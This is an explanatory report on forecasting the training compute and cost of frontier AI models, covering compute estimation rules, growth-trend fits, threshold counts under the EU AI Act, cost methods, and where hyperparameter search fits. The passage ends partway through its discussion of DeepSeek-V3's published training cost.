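# Forecasting the compute and cost of training frontier AI models, and what efficient hyperparameter search changes

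## What is being forecast, and where hyperparameter search fits

Forecasts of AI training compute estimate how many arithmetic operations it will take to train the largest AI models of the coming years, and how much those operations will cost. Most forecasters work out how much computation went into training existing models, fit a trend to the results and extend it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

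Each of those estimates covers the training that produced one released model. Developers make many other runs beforehand, partly to choose settings such as how fast the model should learn. Better methods of choosing these settings can make the preliminary runs cheaper. Whether that saving affects a forecast depends on which runs the forecast includes.

### One model, from first experiments to release

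The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in late 2025. It is a good example because the institute publishes far more about its training than commercial developers do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence.

The team first developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. For many decisions about data, it used models of at most 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models of that size often do no better than chance on maths and coding tests, so the team instead measured how well they predicted the text of correct answers.

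The team then pretrained the full-size model to predict the next token across 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. This took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Next, the team continued training in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on better data with more maths and code, and merged the results. It used a further 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. Finally, in post-training, the model learned by imitating worked examples, comparing pairs of better and worse answers, and doing reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. About 56 days passed between the start of pretraining and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

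The final run is the chain of stages that leads to the released model, and everything outside that chain is experiment. Denain and Wu (2026) use the same boundary in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They include pretraining and post-training, and where a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base only once.

Experiments and the final run can overlap. For the first stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Any branch they discarded was an experiment, even though it ran at full size during the final run. Their cost figure of $2.75 million is for 1,024 chips over 56 days at $2 per chip-hour, so it includes this tuning but none of the work on smaller models.

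### Counting the operations

Forecasters count training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Developers seldom publish the count. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, gives a rule that needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

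The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), it multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer needs one calculation of how the error depends on its parameters and another of how the error depends on its inputs, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. If the model reads the same text twice, the operations are counted both times.

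For the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

The 300 billion tokens of later base-model training add about 5%. Grok 4 took nearly 500 times as much.

The rule should use only the active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has, as its name indicates, 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, so using the total would make the estimate about 27 times too high.

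When the parameters or tokens are unknown, forecasters can estimate compute from the hardware. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, and it delivers more FLOP on a new chip than on an old one. Forecasters convert GPU-hours to FLOP by multiplying them by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that peak the run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large runs. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another.

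The two methods can be checked against each other using Olmo 3, whose pretraining took about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the rule's estimate of 1.06 × 10^24 implies a utilisation of 30%. Ettinger and colleagues report 41%. Most of the gap is probably lost time, because the GPU-hours include crashes and restarts, while the 41% describes the run at full speed. Attention operations, which the rule leaves out, probably account for a few more percentage points.

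An estimate based only on the GPU-hours and the 41% would have given 1.4 × 10^24, about 35% too high. That is a small error by the standards of the field, where Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it expects the true value to be within a factor of three either way.

### What a bad learning rate does

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training begins. The batch size, for example, is how much text the model reads between updates to its parameters. Each update moves the parameters in a direction calculated to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Another hyperparameter, the learning rate, determines how far the parameters move in that direction.

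If the steps are too long, the run can fail. Language models score how much each token should draw on every earlier one, and an overly high learning rate makes these scores grow until nearly all the weight lands on a single token. The loss then rises. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reproduced this failure and found that runs with high learning rates were at risk once the largest score passed about 4,000, regardless of model size. A developer who monitors the scores can therefore stop a run early if it is likely to fail.

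Smaller instabilities, which appear as spikes in the loss, also waste compute, though the learning rate is only one of their causes. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the loss spiked about 20 times while Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and that each time the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the offending data. It also reports that the team behind Meta's OPT lowered the learning rate before restarting. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter open model whose developers limited the compute lost to restarts by rolling back automatically only for wide spikes and letting narrow ones recover by themselves.

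Every rollback abandons a stretch of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a later family of models, separates the accepted path, which led to the final model, from the branches that the team abandoned and replayed. An estimate based on parameters and tokens covers only the accepted path.

A learning rate can also be too low. In the K2-V2 run, the overall size of the parameters stopped changing once the rate fell below 1.5 × 10^-6, and the team suspected that the model had stopped learning. A moderately wrong rate is perhaps the most awkward case, because training doesn't crash and, without a comparison run, nobody can tell that the model is somewhat worse than it could have been.

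Developers cannot look up the right value either. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the best learning rate depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, while the best batch size depends mainly on the data. Formulas fitted by different teams also disagree. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* fitted a formula to runs of models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters. It recommended a learning rate about 60% higher than another developer's published formula, even after a rough correction for a difference in training schedule. The paper also found that the result depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss.

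So developers have to search, but they can't afford to do it at full size. Trying five learning rates with five batch sizes on Olmo 3 32B would take 25 complete pretraining runs, or about 24 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $49 million, while the model's full-size training cost less than $3 million. Developers therefore search mostly with small models and short runs.

### Training compute, research compute and the number of runs

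Discussions of the cost of AI often conflate training compute with research compute. Training compute is the FLOP used in the final run alone. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including final runs, hyperparameter searches, ablations (runs that change or remove one component to measure its effect), failed runs, debugging and models that are never released.

Research compute is much larger than final-run compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) attributes 82% of the GPU-hours behind the Olmo 3 family, excluding synthetic data generation, to development. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 10–23% of research compute spending at three companies. Both figures probably overstate the experiments' share of FLOP because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. Failed jobs,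 debugging and waiting between runs all reduce their chip use.

Hyperparameter search is only part of experiment compute. Morrison and colleagues' development figure also includes trials of different data mixtures, ablations and failed runs. A method that halved the compute used for search would therefore cut research compute by much less than half.

The number of runs is a poor guide to either kind of compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,534 training runs in the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, excluding those for its underlying language model. Just 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute. The 1,472 failed runs together used around a tenth of the total, as did the 80 ablation runs. A search method that eliminates hundreds of trials may therefore save very little compute if those trials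 are short.

### How better search could enter a forecast

The usual trend series contains only training compute. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis fitted growth rates to estimates for notable models and tracked the frontier using the ten largest at any time. The *Overview* of Epoch AI's database likewise defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Such a series excludes tuning runs on small models, however many a developer makes.

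Better search could affect a forecast in three ways, which a hypothetical budget helps to distinguish. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute on a model: 20 on the final run, 20 on hyperparameter search and 60 on other experiments.

A better method might find equally good settings with half the compute. If the developer doesn't use the saved compute for something else, research compute falls from 100 units to 90 and the final run still takes 20. People usually mean this when they say that efficient search makes AI cheaper to develop. The saving cannot appear in the trend series, because the series never included those 10 units. A forecaster could hope to see it only in figures for research compute, such as developers' logs or company accounts.

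Alternatively, the method might use as much compute as before but find better settings. The final run still takes 20 units but yields a stronger model. This gain counts as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It matters a great deal for predicting capabilities from compute, but it changes a forecast of compute only if the developer settles for the old performance and trains a smaller model.

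The remaining possibility is that the developer uses the compute it saved. If the 10 freed units go to more experiments, research compute stays at 100 and training compute at 20, so no total changes. If they go to the final run, training compute rises from 20 to 30. More efficient search would then raise the trend series, even though it saves compute. This 50% increase is only what a trend of fivefold yearly growth adds in about three months, and it is well within the factor-of-three uncertainty that Epoch AI attaches to its best individual estimates.

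## Extending the trend in training compute

The simplest way to forecast training compute is to measure how fast it has grown and assume that it will keep growing at that rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that if training compute for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, those models could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's. Five years at that rate is 5^5, or 3,125. Small differences in the rate change the forecast a lot. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives growth of 1,024 to 7,776 times over five years.

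### From released models to a growth rate

The 2024 study by Epoch AI illustrates how forecasters arrive at a growth rate. The researchers started with models that had a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a well-known benchmark, historical importance, or significant use in a product. They had estimates of training compute for 333 such models, released between 2010 and May 2024.

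A model's training compute can be estimated from its architecture or hardware if the developer publishes enough detail. Otherwise, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

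Better hyperparameters can inflate estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores, because they raise a model's score without raising its compute. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting its curves only to fairly efficient models, and it declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because algorithmic progress would have inflated the result. Still, its figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from benchmark scores, so better tuning could distort the estimates for some of the best-known closed models.

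The researchers next picked out the frontier, the ten largest models at any time. Growth by a constant factor each year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted:

log10(training compute) = a + b × year

The yearly growth factor is 10^b. Fivefold growth means b ≈ 0.7, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

To get an interval, they drew 1,000 random samples from the list of models, allowing repeats, and refitted the line each time. They then compared the single line with a line that bends once, a line that also jumps at the bend, and a curve on which growth keeps accelerating. They judged these mainly by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

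### How much the rate depends on the sample

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, after the bend, without AlphaGo | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, after the bend, with AlphaGo | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
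| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models, after the bend | about mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Epoch AI summarises all this as growth of four to five times a year.

The narrow intervals cover only chance variation in which models happen to be on the list, not the choice of list. An earlier Epoch AI paper defined the frontier as models well above the average for their time. Applying that definition to the 2024 data gives 3.7× a year, with an interval of 3.4–4.0×. The top-ten definition gives 5.3× from the same database, and the two intervals don't come close to overlapping.

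The exact cut-off matters much less, since anything from the top five to the top twenty gives a rate between 5.15× and 5.44×. Epoch AI now uses the top five in its database explorer, and its newer figures should therefore be roughly comparable with the older ones.

Growth rates fitted to small samples are less reliable. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve models chosen as representative, from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet to assumed frontier runs in 2026, and gets growth of 3.5× a year. Its endpoints alone, 10^17 FLOP in 2012 and 3 × 10^26 in 2026, imply about 4.8×. The models in between lower the fitted rate, so choosing different ones could have changed it considerably. The assumed value for 2026 is also lower than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025.

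In the break tests, a single straight line fits all notable models about as well as any alternative. For the ten largest models, a line with a bend fits better than a straight one in every resampled dataset. When Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the bent line scores 201.5 and the straight one 222.4, where lower is better. These two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, which lowers the recent rate from 4.2× to 3.3×.

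Leaving them out was reasonable in 2024, when no leading language model resembled them. It is a bit harder to defend now that developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model also generates much of its own training data.

Epoch AI suggests that training compute grew quickly at first because experiments were small relative to the available hardware and researchers could use more of it, and that growth slowed when runs of about 10^22 FLOP began to require large dedicated clusters. It isn't confident in this explanation.

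The current fivefold rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* is at the upper end of the four-to-five range.

### Testing the trend on later models

A forecaster can test a rate by starting from an old record-holder and checking whether the line reaches later ones. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 followed about 2.8 years later:

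at 4× a year: 3 × 10^23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1 × 10^25 FLOP

at 5× a year: 3 × 10^23 × 5^2.8 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, between the two. The same calculation can be carried on to Grok 4:

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | From GPT-3 at 4× | From GPT-3 at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
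| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew by about 4.3× a year.

The first two rows are a weak test because the four-to-five rate is partly based on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the frontier. Rates of 3× and 7× would have put GPT-4 between 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range contains the right answer, but its top is about eleven times its bottom. Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out after the study, and the forecast did well.

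Extending an earlier estimate of the trend would have produced a poor forecast. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI estimated compute in much the same way as Epoch AI does and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. It argued against being confident that the trend would stop soon.

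The trend stopped almost immediately. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, which was released in October 2017, and used only about 1.5 times as much compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the record would have risen more than 500-fold in that time. The measurements were probably accurate, but the series ended on an outlier, AlphaGo Zero.

### Where the growth came from

Forecasters estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation. They can therefore split the growth in compute into growth in each of these factors.

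Epoch AI fitted trends to models that ranked among the ten largest at any time since 2018. It found that the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of training runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI gets by fitting training compute directly. The results differ because developers disclose different things about different models, so each trend uses a different set of models. Among models with all three quantities on record, Epoch AI found that the product grew by 4.3× a year. Utilisation appeared to improve by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

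The split also varies with the sample. Among the five largest models, the increase in the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth. Starting the sample in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6×.

More chips and longer runs together increased GPU-hours by about 2.6× a year. Extending the compute trend therefore mostly means assuming that developers will keep buying or renting much more chip time each year. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. The contribution from longer runs is limited, since Epoch AI considers runs of much more than a year unlikely in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

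### GPT-5 and the difference between large and good

Up to GPT-4, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with around 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was very likely trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks.

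The reason is a change in post-training. Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reinforcement learning methods that made it worthwhile to use much more post-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI could therefore get a better model by starting from a smaller one and using more compute to post-train it.

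OpenAI could in principle have done the same at the scale of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more testing, data and time than OpenAI could spare while competitors were gaining on it. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments helped keep the final training run small, and OpenAI might have trained a larger GPT-5 if experiments had needed less compute. Epoch AI adds that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute was much higher in 2025 than in 2024.

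GPT-5 weakens the link between the largest models and the best ones, but it doesn't refute the compute trend, which follows the largest models whether or not they are the best. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest runs would have grown more than 50-fold in that time.

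The estimates are also uncertain enough to make comparisons between individual models unreliable. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. According to the later article, GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4, although Grok 4's estimated compute is about eight times as high.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because once post-training takes up a large share of a run, developers can't keep scaling it without scaling the whole run. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and the prediction remains unresolved.

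### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators often care more about how many models exceed a fixed amount of training compute than about how much the largest model uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its final days, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold.

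They started with all the compute used for AI and assumed it would grow by about 4.1× a year. This is a weighted average of the growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's database between 2017 and 2023 (6.3×) and a forecast based on chip production and efficiency (3.4×). They gave the lower figure three times the weight and described that choice as subjective.

Next they assigned 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to research experiments, running models for users and other work. They assumed that the largest run would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and they divided the compute among smaller models using past proportions. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute. Finally, they drew models at random until the compute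 in each size band ran out, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Unlike a plain trend, this method explicitly accounts for experiments. If developers needed less compute for hyperparameter search and used the savings to train released models, the training share would rise above 40% and the counts would increase. But the uncertainty about that share is far larger than any plausible saving. Kumar and Manning point out that an economic model from Epoch AI estimates the training share for 2024 at 90%.

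Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. They consider this strong evidence for the forecast, but it is probably weaker because they set the key ranges using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Some intervals are also very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54.

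Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and run length, then used the historical distribution to fill in the smaller models. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios gave about 10 and 80. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

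Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is almost exactly on track. However, Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models and gives no figure for eight. It also names 22 other models that might be above the threshold, so the true count could have been as high as 55, well ahead of the median forecast.

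The data are even sparser above 10^26 FLOP, where the tally includes only Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three, the lower bound of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Developers may well have trained other models that large without publishing enough for anyone to count them.

### Which runs count under the AI Act

These tallies also differ from the compute that counts under EU law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer checking a model against the 10^25 threshold must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. But developers need not count compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

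Most hyperparameter search seems to fall under this exemption. If a team trains hundreds of small models to find a learning rate that works and then starts the final run from scratch, it carries over only what it learnt. But the guidelines don't mention hyperparameter search explicitly, and their wording fits automated search less well, because a human may not have learnt anything when a program picks the settings and passes them straight to the final run.

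The answer changes if any of the trained parameters carry over. Where a developer merges several models or starts from an existing one, the compute behind those parameters counts. Under this rule, both of the parallel runs that the Olmo 3 team merged would count, while the learning-rate branches it discarded probably would not. (Olmo 3 is far below the threshold in any case.)

The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100. Public estimates based on parameters and training tokens omit this compute, so a database could list a model below 10^25 FLOP even though its total under the Act is higher than that. The European Commission also asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, which is much more accurate than outside forecasters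 can manage.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* states, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. More efficient hyperparameter search is unlikely to keep a model below the threshold, because most of the compute it saves wouldn't have counted toward the total. It could push a model over the threshold if the developer uses the saved compute for a longer final run.

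### Missing estimates and invisible experiments

Keeping the trend current requires estimates of training compute for new models, and few recent closed models have one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable parameters had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The audit is not a full count of releases, because Costa selected the systems for an analysis of compute and capability, but the systems without estimates include the kind of model that a frontier trend is meant to track.

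Forecasters can't treat missing compute figures as random, because whether a figure exists depends on who made the model and when. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 and was still the largest known run in September 2026, so the largest known run barely grew in a year and a half. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP by that September. Forecasters can't tell from the trend data whether nobody trained a model that large or somebody did but published too little for an estimate.

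The headline growth rate since 2020 could stay near 5× for some time after growth in training compute had slowed, because a line fitted to six years of models hardly changes when the newest ones are missing.

Even a complete record of released models would say little about experiments. Training compute can be written as:

training compute = final-run share × research compute

The trend series measures only training compute, which is research compute multiplied by the share spent on the final run. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and that share stays the same, research compute also grows fivefold. If the share halves instead, research compute grows tenfold. With GPT-5, OpenAI's training compute probably fell while its research compute rose.

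If developers spent the compute saved on hyperparameter search on a larger final run, the increase would appear in the training compute series. But forecasters would struggle to recognise a one-off gain as small as the one in the earlier hypothetical budget, which equalled three months of growth. Epoch AI could date even the slowdown around 2018, a lasting change in the growth rate, only to somewhere between October 2016 and August 2019.

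## Estimating and projecting the cost of a run

Turning a compute forecast into a cost forecast requires a price for chip time, and developers seldom disclose what they pay. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip and matched them to models in Epoch AI's database. They estimated the cost of each run from the value its chips lost during training and, separately, from what the same chip time would have cost to rent. For four models, they also added the cost of experiments and staff.

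### Owning chips and renting them

A developer that buys chips can keep using them after a run ends, so only part of their price belongs to that run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as newer chips offer more performance for the money. They then calculated the cost in two steps:

value per chip at start = purchase cost per chip ÷ e^(0.32 × age in years)

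hardware cost ≈ value per chip at start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The purchase cost includes each chip's share of the server and network, and age is the time since the chip became available. The constant 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the 28% annual loss written as a continuous rate.

Nvidia's A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020. Adding the rest of the server multiplies that cost by about 1.66, and adding the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. A year later, the chip and its share of the server and network would have been worth about $22,200, and each hour of training would have reduced that value by 82 cents.

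Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × fraction of that power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

On average, the chips themselves made up 44% of the combined hardware and energy cost, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment, because customers can often negotiate well below the list price. Even so, the rental estimates were about twice as high as the ownership estimates on average. Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method for frontier models, since large developers mostly own their chips or have private deals.

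A developer that buys its own hardware has to pay much more up front than the cost of a single run. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, while the run itself cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. Who can afford to compete at the frontier depends more on the purchase cost, or at least on whether a newcomer could rent that many chips.

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against developers' own figures for only two models, Meta's OPT and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project:

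| Model | Cost from developers' figures | Rental estimate | Ownership estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The BLOOM figure is partly an estimate, because the project reported one total for all its models and Cottier and colleagues assigned 37% of it to the largest, based on its share of the energy used. The ownership method underestimated the cost both times, but two cheap models from 2022 aren't enough to tell whether it also does so for frontier runs. Cottier and colleagues think the true ownership cost could differ from their estimate by up to three- or fourfold when a developer trained on GPUs. For TPUs, the chips that Google designs for itself and doesn't sell, they allow for a fivefold error.

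### Converting FLOP to dollars

When nobody knows the chip-hours, forecasters can work them out from training compute. Denain and Wu used this formula to price the final runs of two Chinese developers:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running at 25% utilisation, performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, therefore needs about 11.2 million GPU-hours on these chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $22 million.

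Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run costs:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18.7 million | $28 million | $37 million | $56 million |
| 0.25 | 11.2 million | $17 million | $22 million | $34 million |
| 0.35 | 8.0 million | $12 million | $16 million | $24 million |

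The highest figure is 4.7 times the lowest, even though the compute is known exactly. This ratio slightly overstates the uncertainty, because a run is unlikely to combine the worst utilisation with the highest price. Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles. If utilisation and price vary independently, the 90th percentile for the cost is about three times the 10th. For most closed models, the compute is uncertain too.

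Reinforcement learning makes it harder to convert FLOP to cost. The model spends much of this stage generating text, which uses chips less fully than ordinary training. Denain and Wu's article assumes utilisation of only 5–20%, though its appendix gives 1–10%. Suppose a tenth of a run's FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation and the rest runs at 25%. The run then needs 40% more GPU-hours than if everything ran at 25%. As developers do more reinforcement learning, a FLOP count will become a worse guide to cost.

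The estimated cost of training Grok 4 depends on the utilisation assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. But performing the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time would require 57% utilisation, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. Perhaps xAI did some of the arithmetic in a faster, less precise number format, or one of the estimates is wrong. At 30–50% utilisation and the same hourly price, the training compute would cost between $560 million and $940 million.

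### Adding experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the compute of each final run by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4 to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning.

The factor for converting the main run's compute to the project's total comes from a handful of cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the compute of the main run. This implies a factor of at least 1.14, since it leaves out failures and other experiments. Smaller models took about 63% of BLOOM's compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. In one published estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure, the ratio of experiments to training was 1:2, but the training share included some hyperparameter tuning.

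This range now looks too low for whole companies. Denain and Wu's final-run shares of 10–23% imply factors of about 4 to 10, although their totals also include basic research and unreleased models.

Cottier and colleagues calculated staff costs from the number of contributors listed for each model and an estimate of how much of their time they gave to it, typically about a fifth. They assumed median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity. On these assumptions, staff accounted for 29–49% of total development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. The 49% estimate is for Gemini Ultra, which listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too high.

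The hardware cost of GPT-4 rises to $90 million when experiments are included. That figure still excludes data-centre buildings and staff, loan interest and the purchase of training data.

The estimates also can't be used to detect savings from better hyperparameter search, because Cottier and colleagues assumed the experiment factor and applied the same range to all four models. If OpenAI had halved its tuning costs between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the estimates would have been the same.

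### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known published training cost is $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reaches this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

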